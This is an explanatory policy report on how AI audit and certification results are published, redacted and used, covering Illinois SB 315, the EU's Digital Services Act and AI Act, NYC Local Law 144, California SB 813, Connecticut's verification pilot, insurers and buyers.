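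The simplest protection against selective publication is to announce an audit before it starts. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that weren't registered in advance, because drug companies had been publishing their successes and withholding their failures. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators of AI to record their questions, their methods and the version they will test before they begin, and to justify any later changes. If the record is public, people can see when a registered audit never reaches a conclusion.

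### What outsiders can do with the results

Publishing audit results lets readers check the auditor's work as well as the company's. A statistician who sees that an auditor tested 1,000 pairs of CVs instead of 4,000 will know that the true ratio could easily be 0.93 when the reported one is 0.96. Over time, readers can also compare auditors. If one firm passes 49 of its 50 clients and another passes 35 of 50, either the firms have different kinds of clients or one is stricter, and readers can start to find out which only when both figures are public.

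Published results also let buyers compare companies, as long as the auditors measured the same things. Brundage and colleagues propose giving every report the same structure, with its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Without that, an employer comparing CV tools may find that one report gives a ratio for office jobs, another gives an error rate for warehouse jobs, and a third only describes the company's commitment to fairness.

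Publishing auditors' names also makes it harder for a company to switch quietly to a more lenient auditor. The company may have a good reason to switch, such as price, but if it drops an auditor a month after a critical report, customers can ask why.

### Reasons to keep some of it private

A thorough report may describe how a company gathered its training data or built its filters, which competitors could use. It may also describe how to defeat the system. If auditors discover that a line of hidden white text gets any CV full marks, publishing the trick before the company fixes it would help cheats far more than honest applicants. Publishing the prompts that got past a frontier model's safeguards on biological weapons could do more harm.

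The argument about candour is harder to answer. The law firm Cooley warns AI developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that developers consider the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that employers have lawyers conduct a privileged review of the bias audits they already have.

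Both firms sell this kind of help, but the advice is sensible for a company that could be sued. A company that follows it may end up with two audits, a public one to satisfy the law and a confidential one to find out what is wrong. The confidential audit could still do a lot of good, because the company can fix the problems it reveals, but readers of the public audit would learn little about them.

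Auditors can also protect their clients with vague language. "We identified opportunities to strengthen version control" could refer to a missing date or to a year in which nobody recorded which model was running. A rule that auditors must mark each requirement as met or unmet makes this harder.

### Redaction, delay and the regulator's copy

Redaction protects secrets without suppressing the whole report. Readers get a fair idea of what they are missing from a note such as "two pages removed: method for defeating the filter, not yet fixed", but almost none from "commercially sensitive". Even with good notes, the company that chooses what to remove also benefits from hiding its failures. Only someone with the complete report can check whether a removed passage contains a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

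Delaying publication works well for faults that someone can fix. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and auditors could treat the white-text trick the same way. Information that stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, should stay out of the public version permanently. A long delay can make a report useless to buyers, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

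Giving regulators the full report lets them check the redactions. But it doesn't restore candour, since many companies fear the regulator more than the public. The loss of candour seems worth accepting for systems that could do serious harm, because otherwise a company could keep its worst findings from everyone with the power to act on them.

If a standard public statement has a box for what the audit excluded, the company can't simply leave that information out. Fixed forms tend to fill up with stock phrases, so the boxes should ask for facts, such as version numbers, dates and the number of tests.

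### How Illinois, Europe and the accountants divide it up

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the state's governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's requirements, which include following its own safety framework. Capitol News Illinois (2026) described these yearly audits as the first such requirement in the country.

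The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also cover the audit's methods, the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow.

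The public learns much more from the redacted report than from a certificate. But the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, which is a weakness in the law. If they ask for access to the report, the developer can still apply the same redactions. They can read the stated reasons for the redactions but may have no way to check them. Legislators could have required developers to give the state the full report without exposing it to the public, because the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests.

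Failing to publish a compliant report can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is anything other than fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to report what it has changed or justify not making a change.

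Each platform must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information and anything that would create a security risk, but it must send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal, so that they can compare the two versions. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so readers need the findings as well as the overall opinion.

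Accountants split the results of one examination into two documents. A SOC 2 report, one of AICPA's System and Organization Controls reports, covers how a company protects the data and systems it handles for customers. The fuller version, Type 2, lists each control the auditor tested over a period of months, how the auditor tested it, and any failures. For example, a buyer might learn that three of 25 former employees could still log in. AICPA restricts the report to readers who know enough to interpret it, and companies usually ask customers to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

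Anyone can read a SOC 3 report. It contains the auditor's opinion and a short description of the system, but leaves out the individual tests and their results, so it doesn't mention the three forgotten accounts. This division is reasonable for business software, where the customer who reads the long report is also the one who suffers if the controls fail. It suits the CV tool less well, because the employer could read about the tool's bias under a confidentiality agreement, while the applicants it harms would see only the auditor's opinion.

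Kalkar and colleagues propose more tiers. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would get everything, as would a regulator or court if the findings called for corrective action. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model would learn how the model performs in that product without seeing the developer's secrets. Standards writers and policymakers would get anonymous data on common failures across many evaluations. The public would get a statement with required sections on what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

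| Rules | What the public gets | Who else gets what |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | State officials get the redacted report |
| Digital Services Act | The audit report, with removals, within three months | The Commission and the national regulator get the full report |
| SOC reports | An opinion and a short description (SOC 3) | Customers get the tests and results in confidence (SOC 2) |
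| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | A standard statement of coverage, result and limitations | The oversight body gets the full report, and others get the parts relevant to them |

This proposal's best feature is that it counts "insufficient evidence" as a result. If a developer withholds its logs, readers of the public statement would learn that the evaluators couldn't reach a conclusion. Its worst feature is that the public gets an overall result without a list of failures. That may be all an evaluator can safely release about a weapons test, but there is no good reason to hide the ratio between groups in a CV-screening tool's results. Illinois has the better default of publishing the report and making the company justify each removal.

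### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has made publication compulsory for tools much like the invented CV tool. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool.

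The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, although US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful difference. The city was relying on applicants to avoid employers that posted bad results, and on employers to choose fairer tools to avoid posting them.

For that to work, applicants have to be able to find the results. In the autumn of 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024, *Null Compliance*) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit results. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer, about as long as a determined applicant might spend. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

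| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Most of the employers were on the list because they had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

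Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 18 reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. There were only 13 distinct reports, because some employers posted the same one as others that used the same vendor. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. This may be because the tools produced few large disparities, but employers with worse figures may also have chosen not to publish them.

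Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe a larger search in *Auditing the Audits*. After hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

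As far as the researchers knew, the city kept no public collection of audits. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. A company could therefore change auditors or hide a bad year's results without anyone noticing, even under a law that requires publication.

But publication did let outsiders check the auditors' work. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that many results depended on leaving out applicants whose sex or race the employer didn't know, which they couldn't have seen if the employers had posted only a badge. Suppose, for example, that a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 200 applicants don't state their sex, and the tool selects 40 of them. If all 200 were women, the women's rate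 would be 220 out of 600, and the ratio would fall to 0.73.

The city's own checks were weaker. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose employer sells these audits, reports that someone told a test caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

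Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. The check therefore couldn't detect the most basic violation, which is failing to publish a required audit at all.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. This refusal is strange, because few applicants know that a tool scored them and most of the test complaints got lost.

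Enforcement may be getting tougher. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner with an early focus on algorithmic decisions. He can subpoena records that applicants and academics can't see. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

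### Why an empty web page proved nothing

Wright and colleagues were careful not to conclude that 95% of the employers in the Cornell study broke the law, because the law gives employers so much discretion over whether it applies to them.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would have to publish an audit. An applicant can't see how a hiring manager weighs the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

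A missing audit could mean that the employer had no such tool, had decided that its tool fell outside the law, or had never heard of the law. It could also mean that the employer was still looking for an auditor or was hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations and call the situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

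Researchers cannot tell from the number of posted audits how many employers are breaking the law. Suppose two cities have 100 employers each. In the first, 40 employers use a covered tool, and five of them post an audit while the other 35 break the law by not posting one. In the second, ten use a covered tool, five post an audit and five break the law. In both cities, a researcher would find five employers with a posted audit and 95 without. But the chance that an employer without one is breaking the law is 37% in the first city (35/95) and 5% in the second (5/95).

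When people know who has a result to publish, they can learn a lot from who stays silent. Economists, including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, explained why. Suppose the public knows that every employer has a ratio. The employers with the best ratios publish them. People then assume that the others are worse, so the next best publish too, and this continues until only the worst are still silent. In New York this process hardly starts, because the public can't distinguish a silent employer with a ratio of 0.6 from one that has no tool at all.

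An employer with a bad ratio also has a financial reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Publishing the ratio would give plaintiffs' lawyers their first piece of evidence.

The remedy is to require every employer above a certain size to file a one-line statement each year. The employer could state that it has no such tool, that it has one but considers it outside the law, or that its audit is at a given address. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and a false statement would give the city something specific to investigate. The city should also keep all the audits in one place, including old ones.

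Newer laws make it easier to see who should have published an audit. The European Commission names the platforms that the EU's audit rule covers, and platforms have to publish their user numbers. In Illinois, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement from 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. In 2028, readers can check the list to see who hasn't posted an audit. Some doubt will remain about which developers the Illinois law covers, because that depends on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, which outsiders can usually only estimate. The law requires developers to keep their old audit reports, but doesn't require them to leave the published versions online.

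### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

People who favour publishing simple verdicts often cite restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C near the entrance. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but few customers had seen the scores.

In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the cards had raised inspection scores and led customers to respond to differences in hygiene. The number of people who went to hospital with food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Jin and Leslie argued that customers switching to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole drop, so the restaurants must have become cleaner. For years the cards were the standard example of a published grade that made people safer.

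In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the question with more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors have to report. They found no good evidence that the grades had caused the 20% fall. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so hospital cases there were bound to fall afterwards. When the researchers ran the same analysis on nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

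The reanalysis is the more convincing of the two on health, because grades in Los Angeles can't have prevented food poisoning in counties that didn't adopt them. It doesn't show that customers ignored the cards. But higher inspection scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, since an inspector who knows that a B will drive customers away may be reluctant to give a restaurant 89 points when 90 earns an A.

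Members of the public can use restaurant grades more easily than AI audits. A diner sees the grade before ordering and can go to another restaurant. The students in New York clicked through 19 pages on average looking for an audit report, and an applicant who finds a bad ratio may still need the job. If publication improves AI systems, it will probably do so because journalists, large customers and regulators read the reports, and they can use more detail than a grade card has room for.

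### Who may publish an evaluator's findings

Rules on publication are of little use if developers can stop evaluators from speaking. After Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators inside their companies, Kalkar and colleagues reported that tensions over publishing findings were already threatening the evaluators' independence.

Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with confidential access to an AI developer usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can heavily influence when the evaluation happens, what it covers and what gets published. Readers usually can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

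If developers can veto publication, the published results can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose 40 of 100 evaluations find a serious problem, and developers block half of those 40 but allow all the others to be published. The public sees 80 evaluations, of which 20 report a serious problem, and concludes that the rate is 25% when it is 40%.

Developers have legitimate reasons to see a report before it is published. Evaluators make mistakes, and a report on an unreleased model could reveal a product launch or an unfixed weakness. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would protect confidential material without letting a company suppress important findings. Technical disputes would go to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work, and the record would show any remaining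 disagreement.

A contract between the developer and the evaluator could already settle most questions about publication. It could give the developer 30 days to point out errors and request removals on a short list of grounds, with a neutral third party to resolve disagreements. The evaluator could then publish. The evaluator should also be free to announce at any time that an evaluation ended early or that the developer refused access.

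Illinois leaves publication to the developer. The developer can also make auditors work on its premises, restrict their note-taking and bind them to confidentiality, so an auditor who thinks the redactions hide the most serious finding may be unable to object in public. The Act's protections for employees who report dangers don't mention outside auditors. The Act does forbid developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage a dishonest summary. It would help more to amend the Act slightly so that the auditor could sign, or decline to sign, a public statement that the redacted report fairly represents the full one.

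Financial auditing already has a similar rule. When a company listed in the United States changes its auditor, it must file a public notice within four business days, disclosing whether the old auditor resigned or was dismissed and whether the two had disagreed about the accounts. The company must also ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's statements, and file the letter publicly. The same rule would suit AI evaluators, because the notice takes a page or two and needn't reveal anything about how the model works.

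## What a certificate changes in law, purchasing and insurance

The more a company gains from a certificate, the more reason it has to fix a fault or to hide it. Suppose the invented CV company has a 60% chance of getting a certificate for its tool. Fixing the tool would raise the chance to 95%, while hiring a lenient certifier instead would raise it to 90%. If the certificate is only a badge that adds £10,000 to profits, the fix is worth £3,500 and the lenient certifier £3,000, so the company may not bother with either. If the company can't sell the tool without a certificate, and sales would earn it £2 million, the fix is worth £700,000 and the lenient certifier £600,000.

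A £50,000 fix now pays for itself many times over, which is the purpose of attaching consequences to a certificate. But the company also has a much stronger reason to switch certifiers instead, since that costs almost nothing. As certificates become more valuable, it matters more who chooses the certifier and whether anyone re-checks its work.

| Consequence, from weakest to strongest | What the certificate does for the company | Example |
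|---|---|---|
| A label | Gives it a badge to advertise | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that no customer has asked for |
| An advantage in purchasing or insurance | Helps it win a contract or get cheaper cover | An employer that prefers certified tools |
| Evidence in court | Lets a jury hear about the certificate and decide how much it matters | Connecticut's pilot |
| A presumption of compliance | Makes the other side prove that the company broke the rules | An EU cybersecurity certificate, for the AI Act's cybersecurity rules |
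| A condition of market entry | Lets it sell the system at all | A notified body's certificate for some biometric systems |

The order is approximate. An employer that accounts for half of the company's sales can make a certificate almost compulsory by asking for it, while a jury may ignore the same certificate.

### Which systems need an outside certifier in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system can be sold, but most providers do the assessment themselves. Article 43 of the Act sets out the assessment routes, and a 2026 amending law sets the new dates.

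| Type of system | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and most other sensitive uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems on the high-risk list, such as those that read emotions from faces | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and prefers to do it itself | 2 December 2027 |
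| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires, under AI rules that the Commission still has to add to it | By 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of AI systems for underwriting loans or deciding who gets social benefits assess their own systems. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, incorrectly writes that these systems must undergo an external assessment.

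To assess its own tool, the CV company checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks the tool's technical documentation against the rules on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight, and confirms that it designed and monitors the tool as the documents describe. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE mark.

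A system that a notified body has assessed carries the same mark, followed by the body's four-digit number. Buyers can tell the two apart most quickly by checking for the number, though few are likely to know this.

Besides reviewing the paperwork, a notified body can examine the training and test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. It can also get access to the trained model, but only if it needs it and has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. Its certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a product.

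The provider may choose any notified body, so it can shop around as other certifiers' clients can. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, however, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to hiring tools and the other self-assessed uses without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to carry out the assessments.

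For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the amending law also lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products apply, so these bodies will need designation under the AI Act by the time most manufacturers need an assessment.

Systems already on the market are exempt from assessment until their design changes significantly. If the CV company lawfully sells one copy of its tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without any assessment. The exemption is reasonable for a company that can't recall thousands of machines, but it gives a software company a reason to rush out a version in November 2027 and then put off improving it.

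### What a harmonised standard is worth

The CV company gets the presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, and it doesn't need a certificate to do so. If it follows EN 18286, the standard for quality management, a supervisory authority that doubts how the company manages its tool must start by assuming that this management complies with the Act. The authority can still prove otherwise, but it has to find the evidence.

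If the authority asks about the tool's accuracy or logs, the company has no finished standard to cite, so it has to explain why its own methods satisfy the Act. The Act allows this, but it takes more legal work and the result is less certain.

Whether a biometric company needs a certifier also depends on harmonised standards. If the standards for accuracy, data and the Act's other technical requirements don't exist, or the company applies only part of them, it must use a notified body. If it fully applies them, it can assess itself. Applying EN 18286 doesn't help, because the choice depends on the requirements for the system itself. Common specifications, the Commission's substitute for missing standards, have the same effect as harmonised standards. Many biometric companies will probably do without a certifier if the standards arrive on time, but more will need one if the standards are late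 again.

Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also follows AI standards or specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system.

Under the Act, a system certified through a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no such presumption.

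Even if a system meets every requirement, the authority can order the provider to deal with the risk if the system still threatens people's health, safety or rights.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813, now a law about designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), started as a plan to protect certified developers from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage. A defendant that showed the system was certified at the time would have won, however careless it had been, unless its misconduct was intentional.

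The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the extent of this protection with a hypothetical company that notices serious faults in certified driving software but still puts its cars on the road, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family couldn't have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer, and the certifier would have risked only the loss of its designation.

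Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. Fathom therefore had an interest in making certificates valuable, even though it takes no corporate money.

The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May version required courts to presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. The family could have rebutted that presumption with evidence, and the company that ran the cars would have lost its protection.

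The change was larger than it sounds because the injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness. A presumption that contrary evidence can overturn might therefore have decided few trials, though it could still have discouraged some people from suing or persuaded them to settle for less. The bill stalled when a committee held it on 23 May, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025).

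By June 2026, SB 813 called for a state commission to write the standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions. The California Chamber of Commerce still worried about indirect effects and asked whether the standards would be only advisory or would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks".

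The enacted text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, drops the commission and partly answers that question. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to comply with a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. The law also declares that the state isn't recommending or endorsing any AI system, which should make it harder for a company to advertise an audit as government approval.

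The rule refers to the fact of an audit, not to whether the system passed. A developer could tell the jury that it hired auditors and fixed what they found. But the injured person could argue that the auditors reported the fault a year earlier and the developer did nothing. The rule could therefore hurt a careless company as much as it helps a careful one, which seems fair. It will have little effect for a while, because the agency has until January 2028 to identify standards.

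### Connecticut's "evidentiary support"

Connecticut offers companies in its pilot a little more certainty, within tighter limits. The General Assembly made an IVO's verification admissible when a private person sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, but only if the state approved the IVO to verify against that harm.

An IVO might verify a medical chatbot's safeguards against recommending dangerous doses. If a patient takes a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice and sues, the developer can show the jury the verification. The developer can't use the verification if the chatbot fails to recognise a heart attack, because the IVO never checked for that. It also can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

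A company also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. IVOs must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change and for suspending the verification if necessary.

The law doesn't specify how much weight a jury should give the evidence, and "evidentiary support" makes it sound stronger than it is. The rule also covers fewer harms than the pilot. IVOs may verify protection against privacy harms, but someone whose data leaks may have suffered neither personal injury nor property damage. The CV company would probably gain little, since a rejected applicant would normally claim discrimination.

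| Version | Effect in a lawsuit | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Anyone sued over the certified system |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care, which evidence can overcome | The developer |
| SB 813, June 2026 | No protection listed | Nobody |
| SB 813, as enacted | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Either side |
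| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Verification is admissible in some private suits | A company that meets the conditions |

### Should a certificate protect a company from lawsuits?

A voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to join. Verification costs money, and its findings can become evidence against the company, so a cautious company could decide it is safer to skip verification. Fathom argues that Connecticut's rule gives companies a "meaningful market incentive" to join. Legal protection could also help small developers, who can't easily predict what a court will consider reasonable care for a technology that changes every few months.

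The Senate committee mainly objected that protection weakens developers' reasons to be careful after certification. Suppose a certified chatbot has a newly discovered fault that will cause £1 million of harm unless the developer spends £200,000 to fix it. If the developer has a 60% chance of having to pay for the harm, it expects to lose £600,000, so it fixes the fault. If showing the certificate to juries lowers that chance to 50%, the expected loss is £500,000 and the fix is still well worth making. With a complete defence, the developer pays nothing for the harm, and its only reasons to fix the fault are its conscience, its reputation and the risk of losing the certificate.

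In this example, the fix stops being worthwhile once the chance of paying falls below 20%. Mild protection can therefore encourage companies to get certified without doing much harm, but strong protection can defeat the certificate's purpose. The March draft also made an exception only for intentional misconduct. The committee warned that this would have given companies using certified systems a reason not to examine them, because they might learn something that made a later accident look deliberate.

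The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, made the best argument against a complete defence. A company can already tell a court that it followed a certifier's good standards, and an injured person shouldn't lose a case because of bad ones. A coalition of advocacy groups added that the developer would have stayed protected even while its certifier was withdrawing the certificate.

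Supporters can rightly reply that a company gets no certainty from an argument it might lose in court. But under the March draft, giving companies that certainty would have meant that some injured people lost good claims. How many would depend on how often certificates are wrong. If certifiers checked nearly every precaution that a careful company would take, few people would lose good claims. Standards for AI are a long way from requiring that, so a complete defence is hard to justify now.

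The two sides have less to disagree about if the protection covers only harms that the certifier checked for, in the version it checked, and ends if the company has lied or ignored a required correction. Connecticut's law includes most of these limits. California's May draft gave the protection only to the developer, so the people who use a system would remain responsible for how they use it.

A law that shields certified developers from liability shouldn't also shield negligent certifiers. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have shielded both. If the certifier has to carry insurance, an injured person who can't recover damages from the developer may still recover them from the certifier.

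Connecticut will test whether companies join for such a modest reward. Its evaluation may examine how much of the industry took part. If hardly any companies did, supporters will have a better case for a stronger reward, though badges and purchasing rules would be safer to try first.

### Insurers

Insurers can reward certified companies without taking anything away from the people their systems harm. A certified company pays a lower premium, and the insurer still pays for any harm the policy covers.

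The discount may be small, however. Suppose the CV company has a 4% chance each year of a £500,000 claim. The expected loss is £20,000, and an insurer that adds 50% for costs and profit charges £30,000. If certified tools have only a 3% chance of a claim, the premium falls to £22,500. No company would pay £20,000 a year for a certificate to save £7,500. But if the insurer refuses to cover uncertified tools, and a large employer buys only insured ones, the company could lose the whole contract without a certificate.

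The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) bases its business on this connection. It writes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Auditors check agents against the standard, and the audit supports the decision to insure them. Kahn quotes Brundage, whose institute AIUC helps fund, as saying that the company values audits for checking compliance with its standards.

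If the organisation that writes the standard also bears the losses from claims, it has a reason to keep the standard strict. But some underwriting firms design and sell policies for a commission while another insurer carries most of the risk. Such a firm would still suffer if its partner withdrew after heavy losses, but until then it would earn more by approving more customers. A buyer should therefore ask who pays the claims on a policy, up to what limit, and which harms it excludes.

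Insurers also need years of claims before they can tell how much a certificate is worth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 3% and a 4% yearly claim rate, an insurer would need a year of records on about 5,300 certified tools and 5,300 uncertified ones. Until then, any discount rests mostly on the underwriters' judgement. Past claims may also be a poor guide to future ones if hundreds of insured agents run on the same model, because one bad update could cause claims from all of them at once.

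Brundage told Kahn that insurers could also require audits before covering frontier developers or businesses that depend on AI. He expects some pressure from investors too. If a developer went public without having hired auditors, and a hidden risk later sank the share price, shareholders could sue.

### Buyers

Even without a new law, a buyer can refuse to sign a contract unless the seller has a certificate, and it can choose the standard and which certifiers to accept. This can change a company's behaviour faster than a badge or a court rule, because the company stands to win a specific contract by a known date.

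Buyers often have trouble deciding what to ask for. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions that the evaluators examined. An employer that buys a CV tool built on a well-audited language model therefore still needs evidence about how the tool ranks the kind of applicants it receives. The employer may be unable to produce that evidence itself, because the model's developer holds much of the information. Kalkar and colleagues propose tiered reports, which would help with this.

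The employer can also use the contract to deal with problems that the certificate can't fix. The contract could require the CV company to supply only versions with a valid certificate, to report any suspension within two days, and to refund the fee if it breaches either term. Then the employer doesn't have to keep checking whether the PDF on the company's website is still valid. The employer can also insist on seeing the audit report, which may mention faults that the standard doesn't cover.

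Large buyers can get all this because sellers want their business. A shop that hires six people a year has to accept the standard terms, so it benefits only if the large buyers' demands improve the product everyone gets.

Public buyers shouldn't require one certifier's label in every contract, because they buy so much that this could give it a monopoly. EU procurement law lets them ask for a label if it is relevant to the contract, but they must accept other labels that confirm equivalent requirements. They must also consider other proof from a supplier that, through no fault of its own, couldn't get a label in time. Officials buying AI therefore have to understand what a certificate covers well enough to recognise an equivalent one.

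## Whether certified organisations do better

A buyer who insists on a certificate, or an insurer who gives a discount for one, assumes that certified organisations are better than others. Researchers have tested this for websites, hospitals, factories and ordinary companies, and found that the certified ones did anywhere from clearly worse to apparently much better. These results are hard to interpret because certified organisations can do better for two different reasons.

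### Picking out good companies, or improving them

Good companies may be more likely to apply for a certificate and get it, which economists call selection. Certification may also improve companies, because they fix things to pass.

Suppose 100 companies sell CV-screening tools. Thirty are careful and have two serious faults a year each, while 70 are careless and have ten each. If 20 careful companies and ten careless ones get certificates, the certified companies average 4.7 faults a year and the others 8.9. The certified companies average about half as many faults, even though certification didn't change how many faults any company had.

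Selection can also hide a real improvement. Suppose instead that only careless companies apply, because their customers have started complaining, and 30 of them each cut their faults from ten a year to six to get the certificate. The certified companies now average 6.0 faults and the others 6.6, so the certificate looks almost useless even though it prevented 120 faults a year.

An employer choosing a tool only needs to compare certified tools with uncertified ones, because why certified tools have fewer faults doesn't matter for that choice. But a government considering compulsory certificates needs to know whether certification itself improves tools, because any difference that comes from better organisations choosing to apply will disappear once everyone has to.

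The most reliable way to measure improvement is to decide at random which companies get certified, much as the researchers in Gujarat did with audit rules. Companies normally choose whether to get certified, so researchers usually track them before and after certification and compare them with similar companies that weren't certified. The reanalysis of Los Angeles's restaurant grades showed that the comparison group is essential.

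Researchers can only match companies on traits they can observe, such as size, industry and past record. If a company hires a good manager who fixes its faults and also applies for a certificate, the researchers will attribute her improvements to the certificate.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

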